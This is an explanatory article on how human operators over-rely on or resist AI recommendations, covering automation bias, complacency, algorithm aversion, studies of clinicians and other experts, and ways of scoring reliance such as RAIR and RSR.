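# Detecting over-reliance on AI recommendations, and resistance to them, in human operators

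## What are reliance, resistance and automation bias?

Over-reliance on an AI system means accepting a recommendation that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. Researchers have studied such mistakes since at least the early 1980s, at first in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where the advice came from an alarm or an automatic controller. Doctors, programmers and many others now face the same problem with AI.

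Suppose a radiologist is reading a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, with AI software. The software marks a small bright area and recommends calling the patient back for tests. The radiologist thinks the area looks harmless, hesitates, and calls the patient back anyway.

The radiologist is the *operator*, the person who receives the system's recommendations and can accept, change or stop them. Calling the patient back is *reliance*, because it acts on the recommendation. *Trust* is an attitude, the radiologist's expectation that the software will help when the answer is uncertain. Suppose that a biopsy, a test on a tissue sample, finds no cancer. That result is the *ground truth*, the correct answer used to judge both the software and the radiologist, and it makes the decision *over-reliance*. If the radiologist had dismissed the mark and a tumour had later been found in the same spot,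 the decision would have been *under-reliance*.

The radiologist hesitated on seeing evidence against the mark, but still followed the mark. *Automation bias* is a tendency to favour an automated system's output over other available information. *Resistance* is the tendency to reject, ignore or avoid the software's recommendations, whether or not they are right.

Over-reliance and under-reliance are defined by the outcome of a decision, regardless of the quality of the thinking behind it. A radiologist who carefully checks every AI mark and still accepts a wrong one has over-relied on it. This definition makes the errors countable, though it may sound harsh. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, likewise treat over-reliance as something people do, regardless of what they feel. Their example is a programmer who accepts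 AI-written code with security holes, even when they know enough to act differently. They also point out that over-reliance is much harder to detect when people ask AI systems about life choices and ethics, as they now do, because these questions have no clear benchmark for a correct answer.

### Trust without reliance, and reliance without trust

People tend to rely on automation they trust and to reject automation they do not. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) nevertheless distinguishes trust from reliance. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Beliefs about the machine influence this attitude, and the attitude shapes an intention. Workload, time pressure and the operator's self-confidence can all keep that intention from becoming an action.

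A radiologist may think highly of the software and still read an urgent image without it because loading the program takes too long. Lee and See describe the general case, in which operators trust the automation and intend to use it, but lack the time to engage it or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. Conversely, a radiologist with forty images left at the end of a shift may think the software mediocre and still accept its marks because checking them all would take another hour.

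Lee and See call trust well *calibrated* when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust beyond the system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Lee and See also use the term *resolution* for how finely trust follows differences in capability. Resolution is low if the radiologist trusts the software about equally on two kinds of tissue when it is excellent on one and poor on the other. A questionnaire might detect any of these faults in an operator who has not yet made a wrong decision.

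### Errors of omission and commission

In the 1990s, the researchers Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka divided the errors that automation bias produces into two kinds. In an *omission error*, the operator misses a problem because the automated aid gave no warning of it. For example, a pilot may let the aircraft drift off its altitude because no alert sounds, even though the altimeter shows the drift. In a *commission error*, the operator follows a wrong directive from the aid without checking it against other information, or despite that information. In one of Mosier's early experiments, many pilots in a simulator followed an automated checklist's instruction to shut down an engine that was not on fire.

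Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both errors. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons to respond to events shown on a map or a set of gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid was fallible and that the map and gauges were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive for six others.

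Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it did not flag, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of the group followed all six, and only one student followed none.

The commission figure has no comparison group, because people without the aid could not follow its wrong directives. Some of those events might have gone wrong even without the aid. The omission figure does have a comparison group, and the difference is very large. However, the participants were students doing a laboratory task for course credit, with no real aircraft at risk.

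The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it, because it helped on the many events where it was right. Counting only over-reliance errors would have made the aid look like a failure.

The students also underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its directives were correct about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. If that guess is a fair measure of trust, they trusted the aid less than its accuracy warranted but still followed most of its incorrect directives.

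### Is it misplaced trust or saved effort?

That last result bears on a disagreement about what automation bias is. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) find two explanations in the research. One is that people save effort by relying on the aid's prompt, or its silence, instead of looking around. The other is overtrust, or crediting the machine with more ability than it has. Skitka's students fit the first explanation better, but they were also busy with a joystick, which took attention away from checking. Jovchevski and colleagues note that in earlier work by Skitka's group, where all the relevant data were easy to reach, a belief that computers make better decisions strongly predicted compliance with wrong recommendations. Both explanations are probably right some of the time, depending on how hard it is to check.

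Jovchevski and colleagues use this to distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In *weak* automation bias, the operator follows the system without checking easily available evidence that contradicts it. In *strong* automation bias, the operator knows about the contradicting evidence and follows the system anyway. The radiologist who hesitated over the mammogram and then deferred would be showing the strong form.

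Under either version, an error counts as automation bias only if evidence against the recommendation was available. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction despite contradicting instrument readings may be showing automation bias. If every instrument agrees with the instruction, the pilot has still over-relied in the outcome sense by accepting a wrong recommendation, but has not shown automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. They discuss reports that Israeli military analysts spent only seconds approving some of the targets listed by an AI system called Lavender. They argue that if the analysts had no real chance to verify the lists, the resulting errors were wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. The label therefore affects whether blame falls on the operator or on whoever set the pace of work.

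### Complacency

*Complacency* is monitoring the automation less often, or less attentively, than the task requires. Bainbridge gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), before the term "automation bias" existed. She drew on vigilance studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She observed that requiring operators to keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

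Bainbridge also called monitoring automatic control an impossible task for the operator. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is working. If the computer weighs more factors than the operator can, and does so faster, no human can follow its decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

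Complacency and automation bias overlap, and researchers disagree about how much. An operator who has stopped checking the gauges is complacent even if nothing goes wrong, whereas automation bias appears in how the operator treats the system's output when making a decision. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found complacency where manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, but they attributed both complacency and automation bias to shared mechanisms of attention. Later evidence complicates this account, because automation bias also occurs among people with a single task, such as interpreting an electrocardiogram. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, use the two terms interchangeably for simplicity. This is reasonable in a review but less helpful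 for detecting the problem, because an operator who never looked at the evidence leaves different traces from one who looked and deferred to the system.

### Misuse, disuse and resistance

Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. She attributed this to skill and status, because monitoring was boring but responsible work that gave operators no chance to practise what they were good at. Her paper discussed this kind of resistance alongside failures of monitoring.

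The standard terms come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who called over-reliance on automation *misuse* and neglect or underuse of it *disuse*. They also used *abuse* to mean designers and managers automating a job without due regard for how people will then perform it, which can lead to both misuse and disuse. Misuse and disuse usually describe how someone uses a machine over time, while over-reliance and under-reliance can describe a single decision.

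*Algorithm aversion* is a more specific finding about resistance. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied people choosing between a human forecaster and a statistical algorithm. People became especially averse to the algorithm after watching it perform, even when they had seen it outperform the human, because they lost confidence in it more quickly than in the human after seeing the same mistake. However, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by the same researchers, reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly.

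Disuse can occur even when operators have not misjudged the machine. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* lists three causes. Operators may not notice that they can choose between the automated and manual options, they may misjudge how good each one is, or they may knowingly choose the worse one. Bainbridge's night shift might be an example of the third cause. Better information about the system's accuracy would do little to change the behavior of an operator who already believes the system is better but prefers to do the work by hand.

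Rejecting a recommendation is sometimes correct. If the software marks a harmless shadow and the radiologist examines it and dismisses it for good reason, this is *justified rejection*. A resistant radiologist would dismiss the same mark, but would be right by luck. Declining to use an aid at all can also be sensible. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with computer assistance, because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer only added to their work.

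### Hits, misses and false alarms

Much of the advice operators receive comes from detectors, systems that report whether something is present, such as a tumour, a weapon in a bag or a fault in an engine. If it is present, the detector can warn the operator (a *hit*) or stay silent (a *miss*). If it is absent, a warning is a *false alarm* and silence is a *correct rejection*.

Take 1,000 mammograms, of which 10 show cancer, and software with these invented results:

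| | Cancer present (10) | No cancer (990) |
|---|---|---|
| Software marks the image | 9 hits | 99 false alarms |
| Software does not mark it | 1 miss | 891 correct rejections |

*Sensitivity* is the share of real problems that the detector flags, or hits divided by the sum of hits and misses. Here it is 9/10, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of harmless cases that the detector does not flag, or correct rejections divided by the sum of correct rejections and false alarms. Here it is 891/990, also 90%.

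Only 9 of the 108 images the software marked showed cancer, so a given mark is right one time in twelve, even though both figures sound good. The cause is the low *base rate* (the share of all cases in which the problem is present), which is 1% here. Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and said that they often arise because designers ignore the base rate when they decide how readily a system should warn. A radiologist who learns to dismiss every mark would be right eleven times in twelve, but would dismiss a real cancer the other time.

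A miss by the detector can lead the operator to make an omission error, and a false alarm can lead to a commission error.

The same four outcomes apply to a *reliance detector*. This is any method that infers from an operator's decisions, actions or bodily signals that they are relying too much or too little on the AI. A hit is when the detector flags an operator who is relying too much or too little. A *false detection* is when it flags an operator whose reliance is appropriate, which is different from a false alarm by the AI.

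### Why wrong reliance is hard to see

Suppose two radiologists use the same software. One examines every image and accepts a recommendation only when the image supports it, while the other accepts every recommendation. If the first radiologist always judges correctly, the two radiologists' recorded decisions will differ only when the software is wrong.

Accurate software may take a while to make its first error. If its recommendations are right 94% of the time, as the directives in Skitka's experiment were, and the errors fall at random, there is about an even chance that the first 11 recommendations contain no error (0.94^11 ≈ 0.5). At 99% accuracy, there is about the same chance that the first 69 contain none. Someone also has to find out that the recommendation was wrong, and a missed cancer may not come to light for months. Even then, accepting one wrong recommendation is weak evidence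 of over-reliance, since careful people miss things too.

Where the ground truth is known, blanket resistance is easier to spot than over-reliance, because an operator who rejects everything from a system that is right 94% of the time will be wrong almost at once. Over-reliance gets harder to observe as the AI improves, and it may also become more likely. Romeo and Conti summarise earlier reviews, which found that higher accuracy strengthens users' trust and that people often stop evaluating the output of a system they regard as highly reliable.

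## How often do trained people accept wrong advice or reject good advice?

Over-reliance is hard to observe when an AI rarely makes mistakes, so researchers usually introduce the mistakes themselves. They give professionals advice from a real or simulated AI that is wrong on chosen cases, then count how often the professionals answer wrongly. The results vary greatly. In one experiment, inexperienced radiologists misjudged four out of five mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. In another, teams of expert quiz players gave up a correct answer for an AI's wrong one less than 2% of the time.

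### Doctors given wrong advice

In the 2023 paper *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

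When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced radiologists 24.8% and very experienced radiologists 45.5%.

These figures compare the radiologists' results when the AI's suggestions were right with their results when the suggestions were wrong. They don't include a comparison with unaided reading, so the radiologists might have made some of the errors anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

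A smaller study from July 2026 did include an unaided comparison. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a University of Nottingham team had ten readers interpret mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The final analysis covered 60 cases. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. But on 14 harmless cases that the AI wrongly marked, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

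The readers did much worse when the AI failed to mark a cancer, but the study detected no harm from its false marks. The AI put three false marks on one normal mammogram, yet only two of the ten readers wrongly flagged it, compared with six when they read it without the AI. The AI had given those marks low suspicion scores, between 10% and 35%, which may have reassured the readers. In Mosier and Skitka's terms, these readers were prone to omission errors and fairly resistant to commission errors.

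### Do doctors notice when the AI gets worse?

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine, November 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI. Neely (2026) summarises the results in *A human in the loop is not a control*. As the researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of the physicians volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly.

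In the last block, physicians could be right only by disagreeing with the AI, so their 58% accuracy means they overrode it more often than not, though still far too rarely. The researchers had also deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual display in that block, which gave careful physicians a second clue that something was wrong.

The physicians who over-relied on the AI when it was useless also under-relied on it in the first block, when it was good. The AI was right 90% of the time and the physicians only about 81%, so they must have rejected correct advice in at least 9% of cases.

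One group had to form a view before seeing the AI's answer. This is a type of *cognitive forcing*, an interface step that makes the operator think before accepting. It did not improve performance, and in the final block this group was right 52% of the time, against 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. The trial had only 48 physicians, so some of that gap could be chance, but the result does not support the idea that forming a view first protects against a failing AI. The trial also tested just one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed much more abruptly than most systems would.

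### When the evidence arrives one patient at a time

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), doctors saw direct evidence that the AI was wrong, but it was spread over 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The drug worked equally well in both groups, so the labels were meaningless.

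In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
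| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average doctor left about ten more patients untreated in the "low sensitivity" group of 30 than in the other group. Given the drug's real effect, about five of those ten would have recovered only with treatment.

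The second experiment shows how following a label can seem to confirm it. A doctor who treats most of the "highly sensitive" patients sees many of them recover and has few untreated patients to compare them with. Vinas and colleagues call this an illusion of causality. Random variation in recoveries could mislead a single doctor, but it would push different doctors in different directions, so it cannot explain why 118 doctors gave a useless drug an average rating of 47 even in the group that was supposed to respond poorly.

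It is less clear whether to call this automation bias. The doctors knew nothing about the disease except the label and the outcomes, and nobody told them whether anyone had tested the AI. Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to it could have been sensible given how little the doctors knew. The experiments also had no group that saw the same labels without an AI as their source, so a label from a textbook might have had the same effect.

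### Is it the AI, or any suggestion?

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, separated those two possibilities. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an algorithm had. Half the teachers saw work that deserved an 8, so the suggested mark was too harsh, and the other half saw work that deserved a 2, so it was too lenient. A checklist showed which answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out.

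When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were on average about 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague, and about 1.6 points if they thought it came from an algorithm. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.3 points, or 22%. When the suggested mark was too lenient, the believed source made no significant difference.

The result for harsh marks shows over-reliance, because the teachers corrected less of a wrong mark when it was labelled as AI. But the label's effect was small compared with the errors they left under either label. Teachers who believed a human colleague had marked the work were still well over a point out on a very easy task. Without a human-labelled comparison, all of that error would have been attributed to the AI.

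On average, the teachers leaned against letting AI grade, rating their willingness at −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. Goulas and colleagues explain the harsh result by saying that teachers saw the AI as competent, but this explanation is shaky. The researchers collected those opinions after the teachers had given their marks, and they also report that teachers rated human graders as more able than the algorithm in both scenarios.

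### Experts who reject good advice

Clinicians also reject a good deal of correct advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw an AI's recommendation and then gave a final diagnosis. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of those cases and were right in 379. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in 33.

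Professors of otology (ear disease) rejected the AI in 34% of their disagreements with it, about twice the rate among senior residents. An expert who overrules an AI may be using knowledge that it lacks, as these professors sometimes were, but only 11 of their 26 rejections led to a correct diagnosis.

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports a similar result for Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. Some changed a right answer to a wrong one although the AI supported the right answer, and experienced examiners did this more often. Algorithm aversion is a possible explanation, according to the study. Examiners may also have been inconsistent, since a second look at an image can change someone's mind whatever the AI shows. The ear study also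 recorded 33 cases in which a right answer was changed to a wrong one despite correct AI advice.

People using a chatbot can lose its benefit before it gives them any explicit advice to reject. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians may have dismissed good advice and others may have asked the wrong questions, but the scores are not enough to distinguish the two.

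An August 2026 essay in JAMA argues that doctors may soon make AI-led care worse by supervising it. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the essay cites a review of 106 experiments that found adding a human lowered performance when the AI alone outperformed people alone. The essay also says that about 75% of studies on algorithm aversion found it, and that it is strongest among experts. The 75% is a share of studies, so it doesn't measure how often doctors reject good advice. Vinod Khosla, who co-wrote the essay, has investments in OpenAI.

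### A contest in which under-reliance was higher

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, measured how often the same people accepted wrong advice and rejected good advice in two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. In one part of the game, a human team agreed on an answer, saw two AI teammates' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer.

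The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. They failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them. They dropped their own correct answer for a wrong AI answer in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The rate of under-reliance was higher than the rate of over-reliance, but both were much lower than those in the medical experiments.

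Under-reliance rose above its average, to 64.5%, when one of the two AIs agreed with the humans' wrong answer, even though the other AI gave the correct one. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, over-reliance rose above 10%.

The balance was reversed in another part of the game, where an AI could answer on its own and a wrong answer could cost the team points. Teams were therefore allowed to mute an unreliable AI. Gor and colleagues found that 73% of muting decisions came later than the ideal moment and 18% came earlier, so teams usually put up with a bad AI for longer than was ideal. But picking the ideal moment requires perfect foresight. A team normally has to see an AI fail before it has reason to mute it, so even a sensible team would tend to be late. Muting still helped eight of the nine teams.

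### Leaving the tool unused

All of these experiments showed people the AI's advice, but at work a doctor can choose not to use an AI device at all. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 205 UK general practices to receive AI stethoscopes or to continue as usual. The stethoscope records the heart's sound and electrical activity for 15 seconds, and its software checks for heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) and valve disease.

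The 96 practices with the device had about 702,000 registered patients. Over the year, 972 clinicians used it for 12,725 examinations, or about 13 each. The rate of new heart failure diagnoses was 0.94 times that in the other practices (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), so the trial found no overall benefit.

Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) reports that after 12 months, 70% of the practices given the device had stopped using it or used it infrequently. Kelshiker, quoted in Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, blamed the extra steps it added to routine care and its poor connection to electronic health records. This is disuse rather than under-reliance, because an unused device gives doctors no recommendations to reject. It is also not evidence that the doctors distrusted the AI.

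It is also unclear whether the doctors were wrong to stop using the stethoscope. Patients examined with it were 2.33 times as likely to receive a heart failure diagnosis as comparison patients. But the biostatistician Thomas Lumley, in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), points out that this comparison is no longer randomised and includes only about half of the examined patients. A doctor may well use the device when a patient already seems to have a heart problem. Digital Health reports that two-thirds of the people the device flagged for suspected heart failure did not have it. Doctors who stopped using it may have missed some disease, but they also spared some healthy patients a blood test or a scan.

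### What moves the balance

Experienced people are usually less likely to accept wrong advice, but not always because they judge it better. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists did better than less experienced ones when the suggestion was wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63% of a set of brain scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% when the AI had added false findings. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times.

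A person can get the same protection from wrong advice by ignoring the AI more often in general, but they will then reject more good advice when the AI is good. The ear professors seem to have done this to some extent. The strongest quiz teams also tended to under-rely and the weakest to over-rely, while middling teams struck the best balance. However, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, found that both over-reliance and under-reliance shrank with experience. Its index of automation bias fell from 1.4 among medical students to 0.9 among physicians with at least 11 years of practice, and its index of harmful aversion fell from 1.1 to 0.68. Expertise in the task is probably not enough on its own. It also helps to know where the AI is weak, and seniority gives a doctor no advantage in knowing that about a new system.

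Relying more on an AI with a good track record is sensible until the AI changes. The quiz players learned from experience, picking the right AI in 27% of disagreements between their two AIs early on and 75% later. They had the advantage of seeing at once whether an AI that answered on its own was right. The doctors studied by Vinas and colleagues also had feedback after every case, but a single recovery is very weak evidence of whether a label is accurate. The physicians in the heart-sound study first used the AI when it performed best, and most did not report its decline.

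Heavy workload is a common explanation for over-reliance, and *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* lists it, along with time pressure, among researchers' concerns. None of the 2026 experiments described here varied workload. The support is somewhat better for a related idea, that people defer more when advice is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. Workload can also reduce reliance, as in TRICORDER, where the extra steps led some practices to use the device less.

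The effect of stakes is mostly unknown, because none of these experiments compared the same decision at low and high stakes. Quiz players lost points for a wrong answer, while the doctors in the laboratory faced no penalty. Real danger might make people check more carefully, or it might make them afraid to overrule a machine in case they are blamed for the result.

### Why the rates cannot be averaged

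Averaging these results into one figure for how often professionals over-rely on AI would misrepresent groups that behaved differently. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that its participants, mostly nurses judging short written cases, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study in which 223 dermatologists classifying images relied little on the AI overall.

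The rates depend on which errors the researchers chose and on the mix of cases. A wrong suggestion that is one category off on a five-point scale is easier to accept than an absurd one. In the Nottingham mammography study, two-thirds of the cases were cancers, far more than a radiologist sees in screening, and a reader who expects many cancers may respond differently to a mark or the lack of one.

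Even within a single study, which error is more common can depend on whether errors are counted or divided by the opportunities to make them. In the ear study, when clinicians first disagreed with the AI, they accepted wrong advice 16 times, and rejected advice and ended up wrong 71 times. If the AI was right in all 71 of those cases, under-reliance happened more than four times as often as over-reliance. But on that assumption, the AI was right in 450 of the disagreements and wrong in 49, so the clinicians rejected 16% of the right recommendations (71/450) and accepted 33% of the wrong ones (16/49). By that measure, over-reliance was twice as high. If the AI became more accurate and the clinicians behaved exactly as before, there would be more under-reliance errors and fewer over-reliance errors.

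## How is reliance scored when the right answer is known?

To score reliance, researchers usually have the operator decide alone, see the AI's answer, and then decide again. The clinicians in the ear-disease study worked this way. Ibrahim and colleagues trace the design to older research on human advice, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and has the final say. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) explain in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that without the first decision, researchers can't tell whether an operator who ends up agreeing with the AI changed their mind because of it or thought the same all along.

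Take an invented radiologist who classifies 100 images as harmless or suspicious, sees the AI's answer for each, and then classifies it again.

| First answers | Cases | What the radiologist does next |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | Keeps the right answer in all 60 |
| Both wrong | 6 | Keeps the wrong answer in all 6 |
| Radiologist wrong, AI right | 24 | Switches in 15, keeps the wrong answer in 9 |
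| Radiologist right, AI wrong | 10 | Keeps the right answer in 6, switches in 4 |

The radiologist's first answers are right in 70 cases (60 + 10) and the AI's in 84 (60 + 24). The radiologist's final answers are right in 81 (60 + 15 + 6). So the AI helped, but the radiologist would have done better by copying the AI's answer every time.

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The *agreement fraction* is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's answer. Here it is 85% (60 + 6 + 15 + 4). This overstates reliance, because a radiologist who never looked at the AI would have agreed with it in 66 of the 100 cases.

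The *switch fraction* leaves out those cases. It is the share of initial disagreements in which the operator changes to the AI's answer. Here it is 19 out of 34, or 56%.

For numerical estimates, researchers use the *weight of advice*, which measures how far the operator moves towards the AI:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |AI's estimate − first estimate|

If a radiologist first measures a lump at 10 mm, the AI gives 20 mm and the radiologist settles on 15 mm, the weight of advice is the 5 mm shift divided by the 10 mm gap, or 0.5. Because the formula ignores direction, a final estimate of 5 mm would also score 0.5. The weight is undefined when the radiologist's first estimate matches the AI's. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no decision, the weight is 1 if the radiologist switches and 0 if not, so its average is the fraction of disagreements in which the radiologist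 switches.

None of these three measures uses the correct answer, so none can show whether the reliance was appropriate. If the lump is 20 mm across, moving to 15 mm halved the error, but if it is 10 mm, the move introduced an error. For the 100 images, the radiologist's final score would have been 89 if all 19 switches had come when the AI was right, and 69 if ten of them had been on the AI's ten wrong answers. The agreement and switch fractions would be the same in both cases.

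### Eight combinations, three sets of labels

The first decision, the AI's advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found that researchers label these combinations in three ways, which they call the traditional, appropriateness and dominance views. The table also shows the number of images from the example.

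| First decision | AI | Final decision | Images | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 9 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
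| Wrong | Right | Right | 15 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

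The traditional view leaves out the decision a person makes before seeing the AI's recommendation. It counts anyone who ends up with the AI's wrong answer as over-relying, even if they would have made the same mistake alone.

Schemmer and colleagues' appropriateness view covers only the four combinations in which the operator and the AI initially disagree. Under this view, "over-reliance" applies only to an operator who had the right answer and gave it up. The radiologist who thought a mark looked harmless but called the patient back anyway would fit this definition.

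In *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) introduced the dominance view to measure how much an AI sways people, for better or worse. "Beneficial" and "detrimental" describe how the decision turned out. In their usage, "over-reliance" can mean giving up one's own answer for the AI's even when the AI is right, so "beneficial over-reliance" is consistent, though easy to misread.

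These differences change the over-reliance rate substantially. In the traditional view, it is 62.5%, because the radiologist accepted 10 of the AI's 16 wrong answers. In the appropriateness view, it is 40%, because the radiologist gave up 4 of 10 right answers. The appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis divides those 4 cases by all 34 initial disagreements, which gives 12%. An over-reliance rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives its denominator.

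Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, extended the dominance view by turning pairs of combinations into odds ratios. Their measure of *self-anchoring* compares the odds of keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice with the odds of switching to the correct advice. A value above 1 means that keeping the wrong answer was more common than switching. In the example, the ratio is (9/91) / (15/85), or about 0.56. The researchers applied their measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of decisions, but in the study of MRI scans the self-anchoring ratio was 6.94. High agreement can therefore coexist with a strong tendency to ignore the AI when it could correct a mistake.

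### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues score the appropriateness view with two ratios. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the share of useful corrections that the operator accepts, and *relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the share of correct first answers that the operator defends against wrong advice:

RAIR = switches to the right answer / cases where the operator was first wrong and the AI right = 15/24 = 0.625

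RSR = right answers kept / cases where the operator was first right and the AI wrong = 6/10 = 0.60

Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal. An operator who copies every answer has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and one who ignores the AI has the reverse. Combining the two ratios into one score can hide either pattern. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also used accuracy with initial disagreement, the share of disagreements that end in a right answer. The radiologist scores 62% (21/34) on this measure, but someone who copied the AI without looking at the images would score 71% (24/34).

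Adding RAIR and RSR shows whether an operator can tell good advice from bad. Someone who switches at random in 30% of disagreements will have, on average, a RAIR of 0.30 and an RSR of 0.70. The two ratios add up to about 1 at any rate of random switching. The radiologist's add up to 1.225, so the switches were better than random, though far from the ideal total of 2.

This check changes how to interpret the experiment that Schemmer and colleagues ran to test their measures. They asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, before and after seeing an AI's answer. For half the participants, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced it. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was wrong on half of them.

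| | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Answer with highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 53.9% | 56.3% |

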